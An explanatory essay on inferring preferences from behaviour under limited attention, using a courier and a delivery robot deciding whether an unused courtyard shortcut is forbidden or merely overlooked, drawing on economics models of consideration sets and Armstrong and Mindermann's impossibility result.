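Besides predicting how couriers respond to tolls, a delivery robot can cross the courtyard itself. The difference between the courier and the twin matters for that decision, because crossing may gain 3 points or lose 17.

Economists face a similar question when they think about drawing people's attention to a product. In *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility*, Allen (2024) found that choice data cannot distinguish limited from full consideration in a narrower model, as long as the observable differences between options stay within some limit. Price changes also have the same welfare effects in both versions of that model. Allen also asked how much people would gain if they always considered a particular option. They gain nothing if they already consider everything. Under limited consideration, the data are usually consistent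 with any gain from zero to infinity, because people who have never considered an option might value it at any amount.

The courier's possible gain is limited only because the example fixes the courtyard's value at either 8 or minus 12. A robot without that information would have to get it from a source other than the trips. A robot that drives through the courtyard without asking could also leave the courier worse off, because the courier has no chance to refuse. In Allen's model, telling people about an option carries no such risk, since they can turn it down.

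Bhattacharya and Martin reach a similar conclusion about new products. The share of people who would pay at least $10 for access to a new product equals the share who would still buy it if its price were $10 higher. But an economist can learn this share only from choices people make once the product is available, because earlier sales contain no information about an option nobody could consider. Likewise, the robot could learn what the courtyard is worth from trips the courier makes after hearing about it. If the courier would accept a toll of 2 points but not 4, the courtyard is worth between 2 and 4 points more than the main road.

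### Raising the payoff

The equivalence has an exception when a subsidy can make a product so attractive that almost everyone who considers it will choose it. Bhattacharya and Martin prove that, as such a subsidy grows, the share of people who choose the product approaches the share who consider it. If only 60% of couriers use the courtyard however large the bonus, the other 40% are not considering it.

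The test assumes that a large enough bonus would persuade anyone who considers the courtyard to cross it. The table shows how often each of three couriers would cross it when β = 1. One treats the minus 12 as an ordinary penalty that money can outweigh, another never thinks of the courtyard, and the third treats the ban as absolute.

| Bonus for crossing | Considers it, ordinary cost | Never considers it | Considers it, absolute ban |
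|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One trip in 24 million | Never | Never |
| 10 | 0.09% | Never | Never |
| 17 | 50% | Never | Never |
| 25 | 99.97% | Never | Never |

The bonus separates the courier who objects to a cost from the other two, but it can't separate an oversight from an absolute ban. Bhattacharya and Martin acknowledge this limit. Their twin gets some benefit from each extra dollar of subsidy but never comes to prefer the option. Allen gives the example of a person with a severe peanut allergy, who won't want a bag of peanuts however much attention they pay to it. A lower price wouldn't change that. So the test fails for constraints that hold whatever the reward, which are the most important ones for a robot not to miss.

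Real bonuses also have a limit, and Allen shows that its effect is surprisingly large. If 60% of couriers cross the courtyard at the highest bonus offered, anywhere from 60% to 100% could be considering it, because the others may just want a bigger bonus. A higher top bonus raises the lower end of this range if more couriers accept it, but the upper end stays at 100%. Only bonuses that increase without limit would reveal the exact share.

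The bonus may also change which options couriers consider, but the proof requires those options to stay fixed. Couriers who are offered money to cross the courtyard learn that crossing is an option, and even a bonus for early delivery gives them a reason to look for shortcuts. If a courier starts crossing at a bonus of 20, the robot can infer only that the courier doesn't treat any ban on crossing as absolute.

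### Any values fit any behaviour

Limited attention is only one way people fall short of perfect rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove a more general impossibility in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns that reward function into behaviour, including every bias and blind spot. A learner that knows nothing about the planner can't recover the reward function from behaviour.

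In their setting, the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, including after any price change or set of roadworks. Yet for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. A courier with this planner would take the main road even if they wanted something else.

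Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. For example, if each of two routes could be worth anything from minus 12 to 8 points, the worst possible loss is 20 points. A robot that chooses between them by tossing a coin still risks losing 10 points on average.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. They find that several absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are close to the simplest possible:

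- The person values nothing and just follows a fixed set of habits.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option.

Reversing both the reward function and the planner also leaves behaviour unchanged and adds little to the program. A courier who wants to save time and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants to waste time but always picks the plan that wastes the least.

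Preferring the simpler explanation helps even less in the courtyard case, where neither explanation is absurd. "Considers only the main road" and "values the courtyard at minus 12" each add one short fact to a description of the courier.

### Does the argument prove too much?

The same reasoning seems to apply to physics, yet few people conclude from it that simplicity is useless in science. Someone could divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in equally absurd ways, for instance by treating the whole history as a starting condition, which leaves nothing for the laws to explain.

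*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay to the paper, contrasts physical theories with preferences. If two physical theories will always make the same predictions, scientists can use either one, so it doesn't matter in practice which is more probable. But two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour can call for opposite actions from a robot that is trying to help. This answers the objection as far as prediction is concerned, but scientists also use laws to work out what would happen in cases that never occur, where an absurd division into laws and starting conditions could mislead them.

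Another objection is that Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but haven't shown, that the sensible explanation of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating values from biases. But human behaviour is intricate too, so a complicated account of somebody's values and biases might be the shortest way to generate what they do. In that case, favouring simpler explanations would rule out the absurd ones that start by copying the behaviour.

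The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss because it needs only a few extra instructions. Under a common version of the simplicity rule, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, so a difference of 10 bits would favour the sensible explanation by about a thousand to one. But the difference depends on the programming language, and no observation of the person's behaviour would change the odds.

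People can judge each other's values, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Most people would assume, without watching forty trips, that a courier likes to save time and doesn't want to block ambulances. A robot's f and q have to come from such assumptions or from other evidence.

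### What an assumption can buy

Some assumptions about rationality make part of the reward function recoverable. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone learn from experience. They first assume that the person is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which action is best simply by guessing the person's most recent one. But no method is guaranteed to recover the values of the other actions. If a courier who learns this way settles on the main road, the observer can infer that the courtyard is worth no more than 5, but not whether it is worth 4 or minus 12.

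This assumption solves the robot's problem by ruling out couriers who never discover the shortcut. A courier who overlooks an open courtyard loses 3 points on every trip, or 120 points over forty trips. The average loss per trip never shrinks, so this courier isn't a no-regret learner. The robot would need some other reason to believe that couriers eventually find the best route.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a stronger result for people whose choices become Boltzmann-rational as they learn. An observer who knows the rationality parameter β and the sum of all the actions' values can recover the value of each action. But the model gives every action a nonzero probability in every choice, so it also cannot represent an option that never comes to mind.

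Another approach is to look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand in a poker game against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. She would make the same call either way, but her reasoning would differ. If she calls because her cards make her expect to win, she wants the money. If she calls because Bob's confident manner makes her expect to lose, she wants him to win.

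An engineer who could read Alice's program would still have to be sure that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that, and the problem is much harder with a human brain. Inspecting the courier's reasoning might show whether the courier considered the courtyard and rejected it, or overlooked it. If the courier overlooked it, the robot still wouldn't know what the courier would have thought of it.

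A learner can also study people in situations where their values are already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) draw on Armstrong and Mindermann's point that a learner must either assume how values turn into behaviour or learn it from data. They describe an earlier method, from *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), that trained a network to predict behaviour from known rewards and then worked backwards from behaviour to rewards, but only in environments with few states. Schwarzer and colleagues instead train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour. They prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, its predictions become as accurate as the behaviour allows, provided that people behave the same way in training and in use.

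A delivery company could build such a dataset from good shortcuts by checking which ones are closed to traffic. If 30% are closed and its couriers use half of the open ones, then f is 0.3 and q is about 0.5. A network trained on enough of these records would learn to estimate a 46% chance that an unused shortcut is closed, and more records of the same kind wouldn't reduce its uncertainty about a particular courtyard. The estimate could also be wrong in another town, where open shortcuts might be easier to notice.

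## What does adding or removing options reveal?

Repeated trips can't show whether the courier rejected the courtyard or overlooked it, because without assumptions about what the courier notices, inattention could explain any choices. But when roads close or reopen, some of the courier's reactions can show which routes they had in mind, if the robot can assume something about how attention changes with the available routes. Economists have proposed several such assumptions, and two of the most natural can lead to opposite conclusions about the same trips.

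### Attention filters

Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that when an option disappears that a person hadn't noticed, the person goes on considering the same options as before. Let Γ(S) be the consideration set that a person forms from the menu S. Then Γ is an *attention filter* if, for every menu S and option x:

Γ(S without x) = Γ(S) whenever x is not in Γ(S)

A courier who doesn't know the courtyard is an option won't notice when it closes. A courier who deliberately limits the search has no reason to react either, because any route worth considering after the closure was already worth considering before it. Many rules of thumb, such as comparing only the three cheapest suppliers or visiting only the bike shop with the widest range, also leave the same options under consideration when an ignored one is removed.

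Removing an option can reveal a preference if we assume that removing an overlooked option doesn't change which other options a person considers. Suppose a person chooses x from a menu but chooses something else once y is removed. If they had overlooked y, they would have considered the same options as before and chosen x again. So they must have considered y, and since they chose x anyway, they prefer x to y.

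For example, suppose the courier can also take a ring road, and makes the choices in the second column below as different routes close. The courier takes the main road over the courtyard, the courtyard over the ring road, and the ring road over the main road, so the choices form a cycle. No single ranking can explain this cycle if the courier considers every open route. Limited attention can explain it in two ways.

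| Open routes | Courier takes | Considers, if the ranking is ring road, main road, courtyard | Considers, if the ranking is main road, courtyard, ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Main road | Main road and courtyard | All three |
| Main road and courtyard | Main road | Both | Both |
| Courtyard and ring road | Courtyard | Courtyard only | Both |
| Main road and ring road | Ring road | Both | Ring road only |

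When the courtyard closes, the courier switches from the main road to the ring road. The courier must therefore have considered the courtyard while all three routes were open, and must prefer the main road to it. This holds under both explanations, but the ring road is the best route under one and the worst under the other.

The robot can also chain these findings, because someone who prefers x to y and y to z prefers x to z. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the test and its chains reveal every preference that can be inferred from the choices. For any other pair, the choices are consistent with either order.

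### How choices can prove an oversight

If a person's other choices show that they prefer x to y, but they choose y from a menu that includes x, they can't have considered x. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, for an attention filter, this is the only way choices can show that someone overlooked an option.

Choices can show in two ways that a person considered an option they didn't choose. The simpler way is that removing the option changes their choice. The second way requires another menu from which the person makes the same choice, but makes a different one when the option is removed. It also requires evidence that the person prefers every option found in only one of the two menus to the one they chose. They must then have overlooked all those options, so they considered the same set in both menus.

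A supermarket example shows how to detect an oversight. A shopper ranks four products T, X, Z, Y, from most to least preferred, but visits only the first aisle, which has room for two of them. The shop puts Y and Z there whenever it has them. X and Y come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and the shop puts T in the first aisle only if space remains after it has placed everything else.

| In stock | First aisle | Shopper buys |
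|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z and T | Y and Z | Z |
| X, Z and T | X and Z | X |
| X and T | X and T | T |
| X and Y | Y | Y |

The shopper never buys X when Y is in stock, and buys Y when those are the only two products. Anyone who assumed that the shopper considers every product in stock would conclude that the shopper prefers Y to X. A well-known test by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which avoids assumptions about how people choose, gives the same result.

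An observer who knows nothing about the aisles can infer the right preference from how the shopper's choices change as products sell out. When Y sells out, the shopper switches from Z to X, so the shopper had considered Y and prefers Z to Y. When Z sells out too, the shopper switches from X to T, so the shopper prefers X to Z. The shopper therefore prefers X to Y, and must have overlooked X when buying Y.

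### An action the expert never takes

The proof worked because the shopper bought X once, when Y had sold out. To prove that somebody overlooked an option, the robot must show that they prefer it to something else, so they must have chosen it at least once when they had an alternative. If the courier never takes the courtyard while any other route is open, the courier may simply rank the courtyard last, so no combination of closures can prove an oversight.

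An observer can, however, prove that the courier considered the courtyard and rejected it. Suppose the courier looks only at the part of town with the most open routes, or at the outskirts if there is a tie. The main road and the courtyard are both in the centre, and the ring road is on the outskirts. With all three open, the courier compares the two central routes and takes the main road. When the courtyard closes, the two areas tie, so the courier looks at the outskirts and takes the ring road. The courier has never used the courtyard, but closing it changed the choice, so the courier must have considered it and preferred the main road.

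So closures can prove that the courier rejected an unused route, but they can never prove that the courier overlooked it. A robot that required proof before treating any action as acceptable would therefore never accept an action that experts always avoid.

The test can prove that a courier rejected the courtyard only if the courier chooses inconsistently. Most couriers would take the main road whenever it was open and the ring road otherwise, whether or not the courtyard was closed. These choices fit a rejection and an oversight equally well. Dean's (2022) lecture slides *Bounded Rationality I* list as one weakness of the approach that perfectly consistent choices reveal nothing about preferences. A courier who knows about a ban and obeys it will usually choose consistently, so the test will usually miss the deliberate refusals that the robot most needs to detect.

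The test also shows only that the courtyard is worse than the main road, not how much worse. That ranking is enough to keep the robot on the main road while the road is open, but not to determine what the robot should do when the road closes.

Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest adding assumptions or data. If people always consider at least two options, their choices from pairs reveal their whole ranking. But when the main road and the courtyard are the only open routes, this assumption implies that the courier considers the courtyard, which is what the robot is trying to find out.

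Extra data are more promising. If eye-tracking shows that a person looked at one option but chose another, an observer can infer that they prefer the one they chose. A change of mind can provide similar evidence. Dean describes experiments that record which option a person has provisionally selected at each moment, so switching from y to x shows that they knew about y and prefer x. If the courier turned in at the archway, backed out and took the main road, the robot could infer from that single trip that the courier knew about the archway and preferred the main road, unless something had just blocked the way.

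### When a smaller menu gets more attention

If a courier sometimes takes the courtyard, their choices can prove that they overlooked it at other times. Suppose that when the main road and the ring road are both open, the courier struggles to choose between them, opens a map, notices the courtyard and takes it. When only one of the roads is open, the courier takes it without looking at the map. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which people search harder when a decision is difficult. Closing either road changes the courier's choice, so under an attention filter the courier prefers the courtyard to both roads. The courier must therefore have overlooked the courtyard whenever only one road was open.

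Masatlioglu and colleagues also discuss a different assumption, which they studied with Juan Lleras, that products compete for attention. Under this assumption, a shopper who notices a product on a crowded shelf will also notice it when the shelf holds fewer products. Formally, if x is in Γ(T), then x is in Γ(S) for any subset S of T that contains x.

This assumption leads to a different test for preference. If a person chooses x from a large menu, they must notice it in every smaller menu that includes it. So if they choose y from one of those smaller menus, they prefer y to x.

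Applying this test to the courier with the map reverses the conclusion. The courier takes the courtyard when all three routes are open, and so must also notice it when either road closes. The courier then takes the remaining road, and so must prefer each road to the courtyard. On this account, three routes are too many to think about, and the courier takes the first one that comes to mind.

| Open routes | Courier takes | Under an attention filter | Under the assumption studied with Lleras |
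|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Courtyard | Considers all three | Considers only the courtyard |
| Main road and courtyard | Main road | Overlooks the courtyard | Considers both |
| Courtyard and ring road | Ring road | Overlooks the courtyard | Considers both |
| **Courtyard's place in the ranking** | | **Best** | **Worst** |

The trips alone can't show which account is right. A record of when the courier opened the map would help, but it isn't a record of choices.

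Some ways of forming a consideration set satisfy both assumptions. Suppose a university department considers only the top candidate from each of several other universities. If one university's second-best candidate withdraws, the department considers the same people as before. And a top candidate remains the top candidate when others withdraw. In such cases the robot could use both tests. The courier with the map can't satisfy both assumptions, because the two assumptions imply contradictory preferences for the courier.

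### Attention that varies from trip to trip

An attention filter always produces the same consideration set from the same menu. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, instead give each option a fixed probability of coming to mind, independently of the others. The person chooses the best option that does, and falls back on a default if none does. If option a comes to mind with probability γ(a), the probability of choosing it from menu A is:

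p(a, A) = γ(a) × Π (1 − γ(b))

The product runs over every option b in the menu that the person prefers to a. So the person chooses a when a comes to mind and no option they prefer to it does.

Suppose the main road comes to mind with probability 0.5 and the courtyard with probability 0.4. The courier takes the ring road only when neither comes to mind. If the courier prefers the courtyard, the main road's share of trips is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 30%.

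| Open routes, besides the ring road | Courier prefers the courtyard | Courier prefers the main road |
|---|---|---|
| Main road and courtyard | Courtyard 40%, main road 30%, ring road 30% | Courtyard 20%, main road 50%, ring road 30% |
| Main road only | Main road 50%, ring road 50% | Main road 50%, ring road 50% |
| Courtyard only | Courtyard 40%, ring road 60% | Courtyard 40%, ring road 60% |

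Closing the courtyard raises the main road's share from 30% to 50% if the courier prefers the courtyard, but leaves it at 50% if the courier prefers the main road, because a worse option never takes trips away from a better one. The ring road's share shows how often the courier considers the other routes. It doubles from 30% to 60% when the main road closes, so the courier must fail to think of the main road half the time. Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices from enough menus identify both the ranking and the probability that each option is considered.

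The model achieves this through strong assumptions. A route's chance of coming to mind must stay the same whichever other routes are open, which Dean calls "weird". Manzini and Mariotti cite an earlier study of product brands that supports independence. They also show that the model would fit any choices if the attention probabilities could vary freely from menu to menu.

More importantly for the courtyard, the model also assumes that a person chooses the default only when nothing else comes to mind. So if the courier considers the courtyard on every trip but takes the ring road because of a ban, the model will infer that the courtyard almost never comes to mind. It would treat the ban as an oversight, which is the opposite of the error that constraint-learning methods tend to make. A robot that relied on the model might then try the courtyard.

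### Monotonic attention

Cattaneo and colleagues make a weaker assumption that covers attention filters, Manzini and Mariotti's model and several others. Let μ(T|S) be the probability that a person who faces menu S considers exactly the options in T. Under *monotonic attention*, removing an option can't make any consideration set that didn't contain it less likely:

μ(T|S) ≤ μ(T|S without b) whenever b is not in T

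So if a's share of choices falls when b is removed, the person prefers a to b.

To see why, suppose the courier takes the main road on 70% of trips while the courtyard is open and 50% while it is closed. The consideration sets without the courtyard are at least as likely after it closes, and they still lead to the same choices, so they can't explain the drop. On at least 20% of trips while the courtyard was open, then, the courier must have considered it and chosen the main road anyway, which means the courier prefers the main road to the courtyard.

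This improves on the earlier test, which requires the courier to switch routes completely. It can also reveal a complete ranking from three options when attention varies, whereas three options are never enough if attention and choices are always the same for a given menu.

The limits for unused routes still apply. We could infer that the courier prefers the courtyard to another route only if the courtyard's share fell when that route closed, and a share of zero can't fall. This kind of inference also requires people to sometimes choose an option *less* often after a rival disappears, which can't happen if they consider every option and only their tastes vary. It does happen in experiments on the *attraction effect*, where adding an inferior product makes a similar but better one more popular.

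### Attention overload

Closing a route can also make it easier to notice the others. *Attention Overload* (Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that removing options from a menu never makes the remaining ones less likely to be noticed. This is the probabilistic version of an assumption that Lleras, Masatlioglu and colleagues studied.

The paper compares the models using two people facing a large menu. Ann considers everything on it, while Ben considers only one option. Suppose the menu shrinks but still includes Ben's option. Under attention overload, Ann must consider everything that is left, and Ben may notice more than before. Under monotonic attention, Ben must still consider only that option, but Ann may start overlooking things. Attention overload is the better model if the learner expects people to cope better with fewer options.

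Under attention overload, adding options to a menu never makes an existing option come to mind more often. Someone who prefers a to b will choose a from the pair a and b whenever it comes to mind, so adding options can't make them choose a more often. Therefore, if a person chooses a more often from a larger menu than from the pair, they prefer b to a.

The model also gives limits on how often an option on a given menu comes to mind. The option must come to mind at least as often as the person chooses it from that menu or any larger one, and at most as often as the person chooses it or something better from that menu or any smaller one. Suppose the courier takes a riverside lane on 30% of trips when every route is open. The lane must come to mind on at least 30% of trips whenever it is open, even if the courier rarely takes it when there are fewer routes.

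For a courtyard the courier never takes when there is an alternative, the lower limit is zero. The upper limit is 100%, because the choices are always consistent with the courtyard being the worst route, and every route the courier chooses is at least as good as the worst one. Attention overload therefore can't even prove rejection, which is possible with monotonic attention.

### An experiment that varied every menu

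In *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2023), Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues tested models of this kind in an online experiment that varied both the menu and the effort needed to understand it. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (2018), reports 12,297 choices by 2,135 people in the United States.

Each menu offered one or more of five lotteries, with average payouts of 20 to 25 tokens, and a default of 12 tokens for certain. Together, participants saw all 31 possible combinations of lotteries. To learn a lottery's prizes, they had to add and subtract two-digit numbers, in one, three or five steps depending on the condition. The default needed no arithmetic, and anyone who skipped the task received it. Each person saw the same menus at all three levels of difficulty, so their preferences should have stayed the same while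 their attention changed.

Aguiar and colleagues compared limited attention with *random utility*, the standard model in which people consider everything but have different tastes. They also tested *logit attention*, which gives every possible consideration set a weight. The probability that a person considers a set is its weight divided by the total weight of all sets available from the menu. Manzini and Mariotti's model is a special case of logit attention. The versions in this experiment also let people differ in their preferences.

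People took the default more often when the arithmetic was harder. Random utility fitted the choices adequately at low and high difficulty, but poorly at medium difficulty. It could explain all three levels together only if people's preferences changed with the length of the sums, and a test clearly rejected a single set of preferences for all the choices. Logit attention fitted every level, and with logit attention the data were consistent with the same preferences throughout. Manzini and Mariotti's simpler model fitted only the choices at the highest difficulty.

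Aguiar and colleagues used a logit attention model to estimate that limited consideration may have led about 24% of people to make a worse choice at the highest difficulty, 17% at the medium level and 4% at the lowest. This is good evidence that effort affects what people consider, and that researchers whose model leaves this out can mistake changes in attention for changes in taste.

The experiment is less useful for telling a refusal from an oversight. At the lowest difficulty, random utility and logit attention both fitted the choices, but under random utility some people took the default because they preferred a certain 12 tokens to any lottery, while under logit attention they hadn't considered the lotteries. The second explanation is reasonable because the researchers chose a default that most people should like least. A robot can't similarly assume that every unused route is better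 than the one the courier takes.

The models in the experiment also assume that what people consider doesn't depend on what they prefer. That is plausible for lotteries hidden behind arithmetic, but less so for a courier if people are less likely to think of prohibited actions, as Phillips and Cushman's work suggests.

A model that fits the data can also get the ranking wrong. Cattaneo and colleagues describe an online shopper who prefers product C to A and A to B, and who uses two search engines on several devices. The engines list the products in different orders, and the smaller screens show fewer of them. Logit attention can fit the shopper's choices perfectly, but only with the ranking A, B, C, which puts the best product last. Under monotonic attention, the choices imply only that the shopper prefers A to B, which is true, and don't determine where C ranks.

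### Closed roads and missing tools

The options available to an expert often change during demonstrations without anyone planning it. Roadworks close a street, a carpenter's saw goes away for repair, or a kitchen runs out of an ingredient. A learner could use these changes to test what the expert considers, but it would need to know which options were available each time, including those nobody used. A record of the courier's trips might show when the main road was closed, because the courier had to go another way. It probably wouldn't show when a delivery lorry blocked the archway, which the learner would need to know to test whether a courier who never uses the courtyard considers it.

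Closing the main road is easier to observe but reveals less about the courtyard. If the courier then takes the courtyard, that is good evidence against an absolute ban, at least for a courier who knows the rules. If the courier takes the ring road, the courtyard may be forbidden, or the courier may still not have thought of it. Assuming an attention filter doesn't distinguish these explanations, because the courier had been considering the main road, and the assumption doesn't limit how attention changes when a *considered* option disappears.

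Closures can also break the assumptions behind the tests. Suppose the courier has never thought of the courtyard, and the hospital puts up a sign saying it is closed this week. The sign prompts the courier to think about other routes, remember the ring road and take it. Because the courier's choice changed when the courtyard closed, a robot that assumed an attention filter would wrongly conclude that the courier had already considered the courtyard and rejected it. Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of exception can arise when people choose what to consider and the menu itself conveys information. Dean suggests that *salience*, the way some options stand out from the rest, may also violate the attention-filter assumption. A missing tool might have the same effect as the sign if it left an obvious gap on the rack.

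A closure can change the value of the remaining options too. If other drivers use the courtyard, closing it sends them onto the main road. A courier who has never heard of the courtyard may then switch to the ring road because of the traffic. The robot would again take this as proof of a rejection, although the courier's attention hadn't changed. It could avoid this mistake by checking journey times to see whether the main road had become slower.

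The timing of a closure may not be random either. The hospital might shut the courtyard on days when it expects many ambulances, and the courier might avoid the whole area on those days. Aguiar and colleagues give a similar reason for running an experiment: in everyday life, people's options may be related to what they want.

People also learn from closures. Once roadworks have sent the courier through the courtyard, the courier is likely to remember that route after the main road reopens. The courier then chooses differently from the same set of routes than before the closure, so a learner that mixed the two periods would in effect be combining the choices of two different couriers. Keeping the periods separate would preserve the sudden, lasting change, which is one of the better signs that the courier had previously overlooked the courtyard.

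An experimenter could avoid some of these problems by removing options quietly and at random, for instance in a driving simulator. But five options give 31 possible menus, ten give 1,023 and twenty give more than a million. Aguiar and colleagues warn that a model may fit the choices from some menus and fail once the others are included.

Pooling records from many couriers would cover more menus, but the test from Cattaneo and colleagues then requires all the couriers to have the same preferences. In *A random attention and utility model*, Kashaev and Aguiar (2022) keep monotonic attention but let preferences differ between people, and they need only some of the possible menus. Their method still requires the mix of preferences to be the same across menus. The mix would change if only the hospital's regular couriers, who know its rules, worked on days when the courtyard was closed.

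## How do economists separate taste from attention across many people?

Closing and reopening routes can reveal what a courier considers, but few records contain enough closures. Economists who study shopping or insurance usually have data on thousands of people who choose from much the same options while prices, advertising and other circumstances vary. They use this variation to try to estimate how many people considered an option and how much those people liked it. The courtyard is hard for all their methods because nobody uses it.

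### Adding up the possible consideration sets

In 1977 Charles Manski expressed the chance of a choice as a sum over every set of options that a person might be considering:

P(j) = Σ π(C) × P(j | C)

Here π(C) is the probability that a person considers exactly the options in set C, and P(j | C) is the probability of choosing option j from that set. The sum runs over every set that contains j.

Suppose the courtyard is open and worth 8. Every courier considers the main road, but only half also consider the courtyard. With β = 1, couriers who consider both take the courtyard on 95% of trips, so its overall share is 0.5 × 95%, or about 48%. An analyst who assumed every courier considers both routes would infer from this share that the courtyard is worth 4.9, slightly less than the main road.

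If people notice every option, then under some standard assumptions about chance, the option that more people choose is the one they value more. In *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, Komarova (2026) finds that a rule like this still holds under limited attention if the chances of noticing the various options satisfy certain balance conditions, which become stricter as options are added. When these conditions fail, opposite rankings of two options can produce the same choice shares.

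Manski's formula is also hard to compute, because each extra option doubles the number of possible consideration sets. A town with 30 routes has more than a billion sets. Researchers can avoid listing them all by drawing sets at random in a simulation. The sum also shrinks to a short product if each option comes to mind independently of the others and each person has a fixed ranking of the options, as in Manzini and Mariotti's model. However, the survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) warns that researchers often choose assumptions about consideration sets because they want a single answer, not because the data support them.

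### Changing attention but not taste

One way to separate the two parts of the formula is to find something that affects what people notice but not what they like. Goeree (2008), in *Limited Information and Advertising in the US Personal Computer Industry*, used advertising, which in the model affects whether a household knows about a computer but not how much the household likes it. The study covers computers sold to American homes from 1996 to 1998, when the 15 largest firms introduced about 200 new products a year and few buyers could have known them all.

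Goeree had no record of who saw which advertisement, so she combined firms' spending on newspaper, magazine, television and radio advertising with a survey of what households read, watched and bought. The data covered 2,112 computers, and summing over every set of them that a household might consider would have required about 10⁶³⁵ purchase probabilities for each computer. Goeree instead simulated one consideration set for each household. The estimated median markup, the part of the price above the cost of production, was 19%, compared with 5% in a model that assumes buyers know of every computer. Firms can charge more when buyers know of fewer alternatives.

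Advertising may also make people like a product more, which would violate the central assumption. Another worry is that people who already plan to buy a computer read more computer magazines. Goeree used the cost of access to each medium to test for this and found no sign of it.

For couriers, a map could serve as the advertisement. The company could give a random half of them a map showing the way through the archway. If 40% of that group began to use the courtyard, at least 40% must have considered it and liked it. If nobody did, the couriers might have rejected the courtyard or ignored the map. The company would need to know how often couriers notice such maps, which it could perhaps learn by testing them with shortcuts it knows are open. The map also must not look like permission. Couriers may assume that their employer would never print a closed route, and then the map would change how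 much they value the courtyard as well as whether they consider it.

### Two shifters instead of one

Agarwal and Somaini (2025) prove in *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints* that a variable that shifts attention isn't enough to separate taste from attention unless researchers also restrict how tastes or consideration sets work. Without such restrictions, they also need a variable that shifts taste but doesn't affect which options are open to a person or come to mind.

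Agarwal and Somaini apply their method to kidney dialysis in California. Patients usually need treatment three times a week, so they prefer a clinic near home, but the economists assume that distance doesn't affect whether a clinic accepts them. A clinic with more patients than usual is less likely to accept a new one, and the economists assume that this temporary crowding doesn't change how much patients want to go there.

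The table uses invented figures to show how the two variables together affect the share of patients who end up at a single clinic.

| | Clinic has room | Clinic is crowded |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient lives near** | 60% | 40% |
| **Patient lives far away** | 30% | 25% |

Crowding reduces the share of patients who go to the clinic by 20 percentage points among those who live nearby, but by only 5 among those who live far away. The difference means that 15% of patients both would go there only if they lived nearby and would be accepted only if the clinic had room. Repeating the calculation for many distances and levels of crowding shows in full how patients' tastes relate to the options available to them.

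Using real data, Agarwal and Somaini estimate that patients have only a 59.1% chance of being accepted by their first-choice clinic. An analyst who ignored the refusals would conclude that patients like the largest clinics best.

The method doesn't require tastes and consideration sets to be independent. This matters for the courier, because people may be less likely to think of an action when it is prohibited. To use the method, a learner would need reminders of varying strength to shift attention, and something else to change the value of crossing the courtyard. The location of the day's first delivery might work, since it changes how much time crossing saves without necessarily bringing the courtyard to mind.

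But a learner can infer tastes only within the range that the shifters cover. No time saving would persuade a courier who treats a ban as absolute, so the learner could find out only that the courtyard's value lies below that range. And if no reminder ever makes couriers think of the courtyard, the learner finds out nothing about its value.

### Two price changes that should have the same effect

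Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, separate taste from attention without a variable that affects only one of them. They let prices affect both, and look for a pattern in people's choices that could not occur if everyone considered every option.

Suppose every courier considers both routes. A small toll on the main road changes the choices only of couriers who were almost indifferent between the two. An equal discount on the courtyard changes the choices of the same couriers, so the two measures should have the same effect. In general, if p is the price of an option, full attention implies:

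∂P(j)/∂p(k) = ∂P(k)/∂p(j)

Under the Boltzmann rule, with each option's price subtracted from its value, both sides equal β × P(j) × P(k), which doesn't change when j and k are swapped. The result doesn't depend on that rule. Let H be the average value that people get from their best option. A tiny rise in the price of j lowers H in proportion to the share of people who choose j, so P(j) = −∂H/∂p(j). Each side of the equation is then minus the second derivative of H with respect to both prices, and the two sides are equal because the order of differentiation doesn't matter.

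Inattention can break this symmetry. In one of the models that Abaluck and Adams-Prassl study, each person has a default, such as last year's insurance plan. With probability μ they "wake up" and compare everything, and otherwise they keep the default without thinking. The worse the default becomes, the more people wake up. If s₀ is the default's share, sⱼ is the share of another option and an asterisk marks the shares among people who are awake, then:

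s₀ = (1 − μ) + μs₀*

sⱼ = μsⱼ*

Raising the default's price p₀ has two effects on sⱼ, because it makes option j relatively cheaper for people who are awake and also wakes more people. Changing the price of j has only the first kind of effect. Symmetry holds among people who are awake, so those effects cancel when we subtract one response from the other:

∂sⱼ/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂pⱼ = (∂μ/∂p₀) × sⱼ*

Dividing both sides by sⱼ gives the proportional change in attention, entirely from things an observer can measure.

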